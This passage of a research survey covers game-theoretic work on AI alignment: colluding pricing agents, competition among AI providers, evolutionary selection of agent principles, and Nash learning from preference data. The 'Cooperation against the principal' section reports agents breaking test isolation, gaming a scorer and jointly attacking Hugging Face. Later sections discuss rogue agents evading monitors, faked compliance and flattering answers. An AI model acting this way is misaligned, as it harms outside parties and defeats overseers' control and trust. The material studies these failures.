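The last two pairs charge almost the same price and make the same profit, but only the last pair punishes a price cut. In the other pair, each agent learned from a tit-for-tat opponent that undercutting is unprofitable, and it keeps its price high even against a copy of itself that would not react. These high prices are a habit left over from training and not an equilibrium, because undercutting the copy would be profitable. Even the punishing result is fragile, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs.

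Tran and Yu prompted nine agents without training them. Only one punished price cuts, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. This weakens any argument that infers an agent's strategy from its written reasoning.

When these pricing agents collude, they harm customers, who would gain from competition, as with the two petrol stations. Each agent's principal is a seller, who profits from the cartel. By the measures of Sourbut and colleagues, two agents that reach the monopoly price have excellent collective capability. Only the untrained agents clearly failed their principals as well, because they set prices so high that they earned 13% of the competitive profit.

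### Cooperation against the principal

In July 2026, many agents cooperated against the interests of the company running them. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

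Because of a mistake in the benchmark, many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve. They looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They divided up the work, and some assigned tasks to others. Wijk and colleagues caution that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse the records, which were not quite complete.

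This resembles the scheduling example on a much larger scale. The agents worked well together, but towards something their principal did not want, and better cooperation made this failure of control worse. The model of Sourbut and colleagues does not fit exactly, because all the agents had the same principal, but its distinction between control and cooperation still applies.

Self-interest could explain much of the cooperation. A trick that fools the scorer is as useful to a thousand agents as to one, so even an agent that cared only about its own score had a reason to join a common search.

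Some behaviour is harder to explain this way. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents took part in experiments that risked their own exercise to gain information for what they called the "collective". That looks like a preference for the group's success, but some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because of what they had already seen, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Others may have expected help in return.

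An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent an exercise it can pass honestly and a chance to help the others at some risk to its own result. If it declines, changing the incentives may be enough to prevent this kind of cooperation. If it helps even when nobody can repay it, a better scorer would remove one reason to cooperate but not the agents' concern for each other.

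## Alignment produced by competition and selection among agents

In a delegation game, people do badly when their agents have the wrong goals or fail to cooperate. But conflict between agents can also help people. In one recent model, AI providers with different biases may have to serve a user well to win her over. In another, agents may refuse to trade with agents that neglect humans.

### Competing to advise a user

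Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who must choose an action and AI providers that know more than she does about which action is best. The providers have their own aims. For example, a medical AI's sponsor may sell one of the drugs it can recommend. The user's action affects how well each provider achieves its aims, whether or not she consulted that provider.

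Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff. The *market alignment assumption* is that there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state y.

The providers' biases only have to cancel out to within ε in a weighted sum, so no single provider has to want what the user wants.

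In an example from the paper, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the defendant is guilty. Their payoffs are:

| | Defendant is guilty | Defendant is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Convict** | judge 2, prosecutor 2, defence 0 | judge 1, prosecutor 1, defence 0 |
| **Acquit** | judge 1, prosecutor 0, defence 1 | judge 2, prosecutor 0, defence 2 |

In every cell, the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the assumption holds exactly with both weights equal to 1. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge acquits when the evidence leaves her indifferent.

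Neither lawyer helps the judge when it is the only one advising her. A prosecutor alone calls every defendant guilty, so the judge convicts everyone and gets 5/3 on average, the same as with no advice. A defence lawyer alone calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. If it lied any more often, the judge would stop believing it. The judge again gets 5/3 on average.

### Why competition can force honesty

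In the *best-AI selection game*, each provider first commits to a rule for what it will say in every situation, much as a company deploys a model with fixed weights. The user then picks the provider whose rule gives her the highest expected payoff and consults only that one.

The judge gets 2 if the lawyer she chooses is honest, in which case the prosecutor gets 4/3 and the defence gets 2/3. Suppose the lawyers were in a Nash equilibrium in which the judge got less than 2. Since the lawyers' payoffs add up to hers, either the prosecutor would get less than 4/3 or the defence would get less than 2/3. That lawyer could switch to honesty, be chosen by the judge and get the full amount. So the judge gets 2 in every Nash equilibrium.

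The general proof replaces the sum with the weighted sum from the assumption. It shows that in every Nash equilibrium of the selection game, the user gets at least

U\* − 2ε,

where U\* is what she would get from a single provider that had the same information and wanted exactly what she wants. The error counts twice because the proof uses the approximation once for the equilibrium and once for the switch to honesty.

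Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults all the providers, under the added condition that the outcome would be the same whichever one provider adopted the best possible rule for her. This condition holds if a perfectly aligned provider could lead her to the best action given everybody's information.

They also prove a version for a less rational user, who honestly reports her estimate of each action's value in every round and then favours better actions without always choosing the best one. The result requires, roughly, that her information and the providers' information be substitutes, so that having one makes the other less useful. This guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. By the bounds in the proof, with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, keeping her estimates within 0.1 of the truth in 99% of conversations could take 600 trillion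 rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The user benefits because the providers respond to each other, not because the user hears several opinions. If each lawyer acts as if it were the only one, a judge who listens to both still gets 5/3, because the prosecutor says the same thing about everyone.

### When the providers share a bias

If a second prosecutor replaces the defence lawyer and both prosecutors call everyone guilty, the judge and each prosecutor get 5/3. A prosecutor that switched to honesty would get 4/3, so neither switches and this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to be honest, because neither could change the verdicts by lying while the judge could turn to the other. But both prosecutors prefer the dishonest equilibrium.

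The market alignment assumption fails here. The closest fit to the judge's payoffs gives both prosecutors a weight of zero and is still off by ½, so the theorem guarantees her only 2 − 2(½) = 1, less than she gets with no advice. The prosecutors have perfect collective alignment by the measure of Sourbut and colleagues, and this alignment hurts the judge.

Collina and colleagues argue that drug companies' biases cancel out because each favours its own drug. This is true if every possible treatment is some company's drug. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and each of k companies gets a bonus b when she prescribes its drug, then the error ε is at best b/(2k), which shrinks as more companies compete. But if every company also gains from more prescribing, for example because they have the same investors, adding companies does not remove that shared bias.

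The same problem affects developers who are all trying to build an aligned AI. Collina and colleagues show that if each developer's attempt to match the user's payoffs has an independent random error that averages zero, a large enough market satisfies the assumption. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires about 415 developers for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. But if the errors have a common source, such as similar training data, adding developers does not remove the shared part. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit markets for shared biases, and how training methods or regulation could encourage useful diversity.

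### What the experiments measured

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can fit a person better than any single model. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent the providers. They also used 100 versions of a prompt to rate films, with average human ratings as the user's payoffs. The best weighted mixture of all 100 reduced the mean squared error by about 52% for the moral scenarios and 75% for the films, compared with the best single version.

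They also compared the survey answers of nine language models with those of individual people, and the best weighted mixture of the models again fitted the people's answers better than any single model did.

In the film experiment, a plain average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version. A plain average should have done well if their errors had been independent, so the versions probably shared some errors. The improvement from mixing is an average over many cases, whereas ε in the theorem is the largest error in any case. In the moral experiment, the "user" was the same language model as the providers.

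A separate set of simulations tested the outcome of the selection game, using two invented payoff tables and one based on film ratings. In the film table, fans of six genres played the providers and the average viewer played the user. Each provider began with the rule it would use without competitors, and the user picked the best one for her. The other providers then took turns offering rules that were better for themselves and for her, until none could. The researchers also searched for the worst equilibrium for the user among those in which providers do not randomise.

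One of the invented tables shows how the bidding works. Each of three states has an ideal action worth 0.92 to the user. A safe compromise is worth 0.78 in any state, and everything else is worth 0.10. Providers 1, 2 and 3 each get 0.95 from the ideal action in one state but only 0.10 from it in the other two, and every provider gets 0.70 from the compromise. Suppose the states are equally likely:

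| Step | Rule that wins the user | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1's first offer | Ideal action in state 1, otherwise the compromise | 0.83 |
| Provider 2 outbids it | Ideal action in states 1 and 2, otherwise the compromise | 0.87 |
| Provider 3 outbids it | Ideal action in every state | 0.92 |

With all five providers in that table, the worst equilibrium also gives her 0.92. With only providers 1 and 2, it gives her 0.87, and with provider 4 alone she gets 0.55.

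The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound in any of the tables, though it sometimes equalled it. In the film table, bidding gave her a higher payoff than the worst equilibrium for about a quarter of the provider groups. Adding a second provider usually produced a large improvement. The researchers acknowledge that these simulations are simple and mainly serve to check the theory. The simulations represent providers as rows of numbers rather than as companies or models with their own strategies.

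### Side deals and unverifiable advice

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider changing its rule alone, and Collina and colleagues do not analyse collusion. In the court example, the lawyers' joint payoff equals the judge's, so any collusion that harmed her would leave them less to share.

Such a deal becomes possible if one lawyer has more at stake. Suppose all the prosecutor's payoffs triple. The assumption still holds, with a weight of 1/3 on the prosecutor, but the prosecutor now gets 4 if the judge hears the truth and 5 if she convicts everyone. The prosecutor could pay the defence 0.8 to stay silent and still have 4.2. The defence would accept because honesty earns it only 2/3. The judge's payoff would fall back to 5/3.

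The proof also assumes that the user can recognise good advice. If the judge never finds out who was guilty, a lawyer that becomes honest cannot show her that its advice has improved, and so cannot win her over. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a user who makes the best possible use of each model and draws correct conclusions from its output. They want future work to find methods that demand less of users.

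Their model also assumes that providers cannot change their rules after the user has chosen. This assumption fits AI models with fixed weights better than agents that remember past sessions and adapt. For such agents, the paper suggests "cheap talk" models, in which nobody is committed to a rule.

### Many users with different aims

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from one user, such as the judge, to the many users that AI providers serve. It assumes that each provider's payoff is approximately a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's own payoff is approximately a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user.

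If providers can offer each user a different rule, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the providers' common information. Only some of the providers need to satisfy the assumption, so the result still holds if a badly biased provider joins.

If each provider has to use the same rule for everyone, the guarantee can fail. Suppose provider 1 wants user 1 to be well informed but cares even more that user 2 stays ignorant, and provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If the providers can personalise their rules, each informs the user it wants to help. But under a single public rule, informing one user means informing both, so each provider prefers to reveal nothing and neither user learns anything.

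When providers can reveal everything they know, a stronger assumption restores the guarantee. Some of the providers' payoffs must be weighted sums of the users' payoffs, and together these providers must give every user some weight. This is harder to satisfy. On survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the fit was about 40% worse than under the weaker assumption. It is also fragile, because one new user can break the guarantee for everyone else.

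Personalisation helps only because providers compete. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single provider with private channels can exploit each user separately.

### Farms that feed humans

In the market model, the user chooses whom to deal with. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) imagines a future in which AI agents make most economic decisions and humans have set only the agents' initial principles. Agents that give less to humans can grow faster, so he asks which principles would survive.

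His agents run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and each farm must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. A farm can send part of its beer to humans and invest the rest in expansion. Some farms fail in every round, and the survivors win the vacant farms in proportion to what they invest. A new farm inherits its parent's principles.

The main types of agent are:

| Type | Shares beer with humans | Trades with |
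|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Never | Anyone |
| Altruist | Always | Anyone |
| Altruistic enforcer | Always | Farms that share |
| Norm enforcer | Always | Farms that share and are at least as strict about their partners |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | When its type is a large enough majority | Only its own type when in the majority, otherwise anyone |

A "norm" here is a principle that the agents hold themselves, not a rule imposed from outside.

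A type's *fitness* is the average amount of beer it has left to invest. Types with above-average fitness become more common. A population is *evolutionarily stable* if it returns to its original mix after any sufficiently small group of newcomers of a single type arrives. Chassang calls a population aligned if it is evolutionarily stable and humans receive some beer. Any positive amount counts, so the definition does not ensure that humans get enough.

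Evolutionary stability is closely related to Nash equilibrium. If all agents in a stable population have the same type, no newcomer can have higher fitness in it, because a fitter type would spread. The shared type is therefore a best reply to itself in a game where strategies are types and payoffs are fitness. Agents don't have to choose this reply, because selection removes those that do worse.

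### Which populations last

Suppose sharing means giving half. Altruists keep ½ from each trade, so a selfish newcomer that keeps 1 spreads quickly.

Altruistic enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, but altruists that do not enforce can persist among them because they do just as well. If selfish farms appear, these altruists do better than the enforcers because they have more trading partners. Enforcement can then fade away, and selfishness can spread. Adding a rule to trade only with enforcers creates the same problem, because nobody enforces the new rule. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules gives stable alignment, whereas an entirely selfish population is stable.

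Norm enforcers avoid this problem because they refuse to trade with anyone who relaxes any part of their rule, including the requirement to enforce it. If a fraction q of farms is selfish, a norm enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − q and keeps half, for a fitness of ½(1 − q). A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so its fitness is q. The norm enforcers do better as long as q is below 1/3, so a population of them is evolutionarily stable.

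Stability against small groups may not be enough if mutations keep occurring. In a population of N farms, with just these two types and very rare mutations, Chassang shows that the long-run share of enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)),

where s is the share of beer they give to humans. With ten farms and s = ½, this is about 0.2%. A single selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers with probability 0.026, while a single enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability 0.00005.

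But the long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. With 100 farms, a single selfish mutant has about a 4 in a billion billion chance of taking over. When mutations are rare, the result is therefore a poor guide to how long alignment would last in a large population, though frequent mutations could end it much sooner.

Pragmatic norm enforcers behave selfishly when they are in the minority, so they lose nothing by being outnumbered. They begin to exclude others only once they make up at least half the population. If they give half when fully sharing, they must not start sharing until they make up at least two-thirds of the population, when giving half would leave them no worse off than selfish farms. Under these conditions, and again with rare mutations and one selfish rival type, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. However, humans get nothing from pragmatic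 farms when there are too few of them.

### The farms run by a language model

Chassang also ran the farms with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each of 100 farms had a short written constitution, which its trading partner could read. All the farms in a simulation started with the same constitution, which told them to return at least half their beer to humans, though the pragmatic version allowed 30% when the partner made no commitment to share. After each round, the model revised every constitution in the light of recent results, and 40 farms were replaced. These are averages over ten simulations of 100 rounds:

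| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but barely more beer, because they turned down so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers sent the largest share and the most beer. A smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results.

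Alignment declined under every constitution. For the three non-pragmatic types, the share sent to humans averaged about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Selection may not be the only cause, because each constitution was also the farm's only memory, and notes about which seeds grew best could crowd out principles about humans. The pragmatic constitution also differed from the one in the theorem, since its farms always shared something and judged the state of the population from the average share sent to humans. The simulation therefore supports the general idea more than the exact result.

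### Why detection becomes part of alignment

Norm enforcers protect humans only if they can recognise a selfish farm. Suppose they recognise one with probability d and otherwise trade with it. A rare selfish farm then keeps 1 − d on average, while an enforcer that gives a share s of its beer to humans keeps 1 − s, so the enforcers can stop selfish farms from spreading only if d is greater than s. If they give away half their beer, for example, they have to recognise selfish farms more than half the time.

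Chassang says the main strong assumption of his model is that agents can read each other's constitutions. An agent could display a generous constitution but share none of its beer. Even an honest developer may struggle to prove, without revealing trade secrets, that an agent applies its constitution to every decision. One alternative he suggests is that agents judge each other by their past actions.

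He therefore argues that detecting and communicating bad behaviour should be alignment objectives in their own right. He compares rogue agents to insurgents, who depend on hiding in a larger population. A central monitor cannot watch every interaction, but the surrounding agents can notice problems, preserve the evidence and explain it clearly to humans or other agents. He expects this task to stay useful even when the agents' other objectives change.

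Collusion is harder for norm enforcers to resist. When half is shared, they can resist selfish farms only while those farms make up less than a third of the population, so a larger group that turned selfish together would win. Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcement as a response to large invasions, but his model treats them as accidental rather than planned. He notes that in the attack on Hugging Face, agents recruited others by spreading ideas rather than by copying themselves, but he leaves this kind of spread out of the model for simplicity.

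If every agent has the same fault, enforcement can preserve it. Suppose all the constitutions count beer as "returned to humans" once it reaches a warehouse that nobody can open. A strict norm enforcer, which rejects any different principle, would refuse to trade with a farm that corrected the mistake. Faults can also spread between agents. In the Hugging Face case, one agent passed on a mistaken account of how its exercise was scored, and later agents accepted it. Chassang proposes detecting rogue agents early and using set procedures to contain them and anything they have written. Chassang also recommends reserving some advanced models for monitoring, so that other agents have had no chance to adapt to them.

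He also says that this kind of enforcement cannot work if production becomes concentrated in a few agents, because an agent that needs no partners loses nothing when others refuse to trade. He argues that it could still work if many separate agents used the same few language models, since the agents could follow different principles. But a flaw in a shared model could affect all the agents using it at once.

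### When agents depend on people for repair

Selection can sometimes favour alignment when AI systems share faults. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that share technology and so may all fail together. A line of systems that spends some resources on helping humans grows more slowly in normal times, but it recovers better after a failure if people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them.

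The insurance loses its value if people cannot tell which systems helped them, or if the systems learn to repair themselves. People may also stop checking, since checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefit. Punishing bad systems is not a simple substitute. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties have to be strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour, but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control becomes more advantageous than complying. Even when selection favours some alignment, it may be too little for humans to survive.

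## The aligned policy as the equilibrium of a preference game

Versions of a single language model can also compete during training. Two versions answer the same question, people say which answer they prefer, and the goal is to train a version that no other can beat. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines that version as the Nash equilibrium of a game.

The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), also starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A program then scores every answer, tending to give higher scores to those people prefer, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. Munos and colleagues replace the score with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and estimates how many people would prefer the first.

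### The game and its guarantee

Let P(y ≻ y′ | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ when the prompt is x. A policy π gives each possible answer a probability. When π competes with another policy π′, its payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x, answers y from π and answers y′ from π′.

The rival gets 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so one policy's gain is the other's loss. The aligned policy π\* is the one whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. It satisfies the *saddle-point condition*

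P(π ≻ π\*) ≤ P(π\* ≻ π\*) ≤ P(π\* ≻ π) for every policy π.

The left-hand inequality is Nash's condition that no policy does better against π\* than π\* itself does. The middle term is ½ because a policy that faces a copy of itself wins half the time, so the right-hand inequality means that π\* wins at least half the time against any rival.

If the game has several equilibria, they all carry this guarantee, so training can't get stuck in one that everyone would like to leave, as players can in the prisoner's dilemma. But the guarantee is an average over people. A policy can satisfy it with the support of 51% of people, even when the other 49% always prefer a rival policy.

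### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a loop, called a *Condorcet cycle*. The table shows how often the answer in each row wins.

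| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No score fits these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair of answers is tied, a score can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if they contain no such cycle.

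The game still has an equilibrium. Suppose a policy gives the answers with probabilities a, b and c. Rivals that always give the same answer beat it this often:

- Always A: ½ + (b − c)/6
- Always B: ½ + (c − a)/6
- Always C: ½ + (a − b)/6

None of these can exceed ½ in equilibrium, so b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b. All three probabilities must therefore be 1/3.

Cai and colleagues describe the *duality gap*, which measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any rival can get against the policy, minus the policy's own lowest win rate. A policy that always answers A loses to C two-thirds of the time, so its gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The equal mixture has a gap of zero. Nobody can test a language model against every possible rival, so a gap measured in practice may be smaller than the true gap.

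### The same solution in voting theory

Voting theorists reached this solution decades earlier. Germain Kreweras introduced *maximal lotteries* in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn later developed the theory. The margin between two answers is

M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y),

and a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities whose average margin against any other set is at least zero. Since M = 2P − 1, this is the same as winning at least half the time. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the two solutions coincide for a single prompt with finitely many answers. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this also holds when some people are indifferent, provided each tie counts as half a win.

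Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with a method that approximates maximal lotteries. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. Two-fifths of the people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three-fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Although most people ranked blue first, the model almost always output red after RLHF, whereas it almost always output blue after training with the maximal-lottery method.

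RLHF chose red because its scores rank answers by how often they win against a random alternative, which voting theorists call the *Borda rule*. Of every five people, all prefer red to green and two prefer red to blue, so red gets seven wins. Blue gets three wins against each of the other colours, for a total of six. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green, RLHF switched to blue. With cyclic preferences, RLHF gave only green, while the other method gave each colour about a third of the time.

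They count the choice of red as a failure, but red is nobody's last choice, while two-fifths of people like blue least. Suppose everyone values their favourite colour at 1, their second choice at u and their last choice at 0. For five people, blue has a total value of 3 and red has 2 + 3u, so red's total is higher whenever u exceeds 1/3. The stronger objection to RLHF is that its choice between red and blue depended on whether green was available.

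### What the penalty changes

Preference models can be unreliable on answers unlike those people have compared. Munos and colleagues therefore add a penalty for straying from a *reference model* μ, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalised payoff is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium.

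The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The saddle-point condition now gives

P(π\* ≻ π) ≥ ½ + τ[KL(π\*, μ) − KL(π, μ)].

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy that is at least as close to the reference model, but it can win less than half the time against policies that are further away.

For example, suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, but the reference model answers A only 10% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium is always to answer A. With the penalty, the equilibrium odds of answering A are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(1/(6τ)). The policy answers A 76% of the time at τ = 0.05, but only 37% of the time at τ = 0.1, where a rival that always answers A beats it in 60% of comparisons. The penalty can therefore make the policy usually give the answer that a large majority likes less, if the reference model favors that answer.

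### From the first methods to 2026

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study this kind of learning problem. Other early work compared a policy's answers only with those of a fixed opponent. Cai and colleagues point out that this does not protect the policy against stronger opponents, which is why later methods train it against opponents that improve.

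If each new policy is a best reply to the last, training can cycle. In the three-answer example, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. With many methods, the policies keep changing and only their average approaches the equilibrium. This is awkward for language models because storing and running many versions takes a lot of memory and computation.

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. They proved that the latest policy itself approaches the penalised equilibrium, with a divergence of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks.

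They also tried the idea on a language model that summarises text. Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries:

| Opponent during training | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model only | 94% | 15% |
| The current policy only | 98% | 49% |
| The current policy, with a weight of 1/8 on the starting model | 98% | 60% |

The model in the last row beat each of the 13 others. The model trained only against the starting model did badly against everything else. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not aim to show that their approach is better than RLHF, since the two use different learned models of human preferences.

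Cai and colleagues divide later work by whether the average policy or the final policy is guaranteed to converge. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), which calls the equilibrium the "von Neumann winner", belongs to the first group. Newer methods, such as Iterative Nash Policy Optimization and COMAL, belong to the second. But *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that most analyses treat the game as known, when in practice developers can learn the payoffs only by paying for comparisons. Developers also have to choose which policies to compare, because some weaknesses show up only against certain opponents.

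### The opponent disappears after training

The players in this game are candidate policies. Once training ends, one of them becomes the finished model and the opponent has no further role. The definition therefore doesn't cover how deployed agents treat each other, which Montes and Sierra's alignment equilibrium describes.

Suppose two people are about to play a one-round prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each asks a copy of the trained model for advice. During training, annotators put themselves in the user's place and preferred the advice to defect. Both copies give that advice, and both users do worse than if they had cooperated. No rival policy could have beaten the model in training, because the annotators judged one user's advice at a time.

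Training against an opponent exposes answers that people like less than some alternative. It does not make the finished model hostile to other agents. If people prefer cooperative answers, the equilibrium policy cooperates.

### Majorities and minorities

If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the unpenalised equilibrium policy always gives that answer. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers beat one another in a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy never gives any of the first three. If the same 51% of people are in the majority on every contested question, the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

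Liu and colleagues reply that such a winner is unlikely when there are many possible answers. If each person's ranking is drawn at random from a broad class of distributions, the chance that one exists falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. They also prove, again assuming no ties, that the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences.

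This conclusion depends on the number of people being fixed while the number of answers grows. If the list of answers is fixed and some are more popular than others, as their model allows, asking more people averages out the randomness, and the most popular answer almost certainly beats the rest. With three answers, Liu and colleagues find that only about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle.

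Even when the equilibrium does mix answers, it need not treat minorities fairly. Suppose the three groups in the cycle have different sizes:

| Ranking | Share of people | How often the policy gives their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 40% |

The smallest group gets its favourite answer four times as often as the slightly larger group. Mixing answers makes the policy hard to beat, and any benefit to a minority is a side effect.

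*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy. It requires the probability of each group's preferred answer to be at least a fixed fraction of the group's share of the population. If that fraction is one and people split 60–40 between two answers, the policy gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. People then get the answer they prefer 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% under majority rule, but the minority gets its preferred answer 40% of the time instead of never. Proportionality suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. If 10% of people prefer a false answer about a medicine, the policy should not give that answer 10% of the time.

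Halpern and colleagues describe other options, such as showing several answers side by side or choosing a policy to match what the user says they want. In an assistance game, the model would likewise learn what the particular user wants rather than what a random person prefers. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce people's existing views.

Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.06 for A and 0.4 for B, but if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, the equilibrium policy always gives A.

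However, people who barely care often choose almost at random, so the comparisons contain some information about strength of feeling. In a standard model, someone who values y more than y′ by d picks y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)), so choices become more reliable as η rises. In the example, A wins 53% of comparisons at η = 20 but only 38% at η = 5, so the equilibrium switches from A to B.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this model to compare the average value people could get with what they do get. For large η, the equilibrium policy falls short by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case. As Halpern and colleagues explain, no method can guarantee a smaller factor from one comparison per person. Without a penalty, RLHF falls short by a factor of at least about η in its worst case. Nash learning is therefore safer by this standard, though people may still get only a small fraction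 of the possible value.

The result also depends on who takes part. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies the method to ranking AI models, gives an example in which English speakers have a clear favourite and speakers of another language do not. Small changes in the mix of the two groups can change the lottery. The paper's remedy is to choose the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible populations.

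### Preferring an answer and valuing what it does

A comparison records which of two texts someone chose, and people can choose against their own values. For example, someone who values honesty may still prefer the answer that flatters them. If most annotators do this, a flattering policy beats an honest one and can be the equilibrium. Montes and Sierra's definition, by contrast, requires someone to name the value and write a formula for it.

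Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They ask what it means for a person to prefer one answer to another, and whether showing people pairs of sentences can reveal that preference. They also note that which answer is right depends on context, since a joke that works in a comedy show may be out of place at work. If developers do not solve such problems, or collect preferences from an unrepresentative group, they could align models with the wrong values.

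One reply is that comparisons capture values people cannot put into a formula. Halpern and colleagues point out that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. For example, most people shown both outcomes would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, although Montes and Sierra's formula for equality gives them the same score.

Developers can also ask annotators which answer is more honest instead of which is better. The equilibrium is then the policy that is hardest to beat on honesty, as judged by the annotators. This brings the payoff closer to measuring a value, but annotators can only judge what they can see, so they may rate a convincing lie as more honest than an awkward truth.

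The payoff may come from a learned preference model rather than directly from people. Munos and colleagues suggest starting this model from a language model's judgements and refining it with human data. Training then finds the equilibrium of the game the model defines, so the model's mistakes carry over into the result. If the model overrates long answers, a policy that pads its answers can be unbeatable in training and still lose when people judge it.
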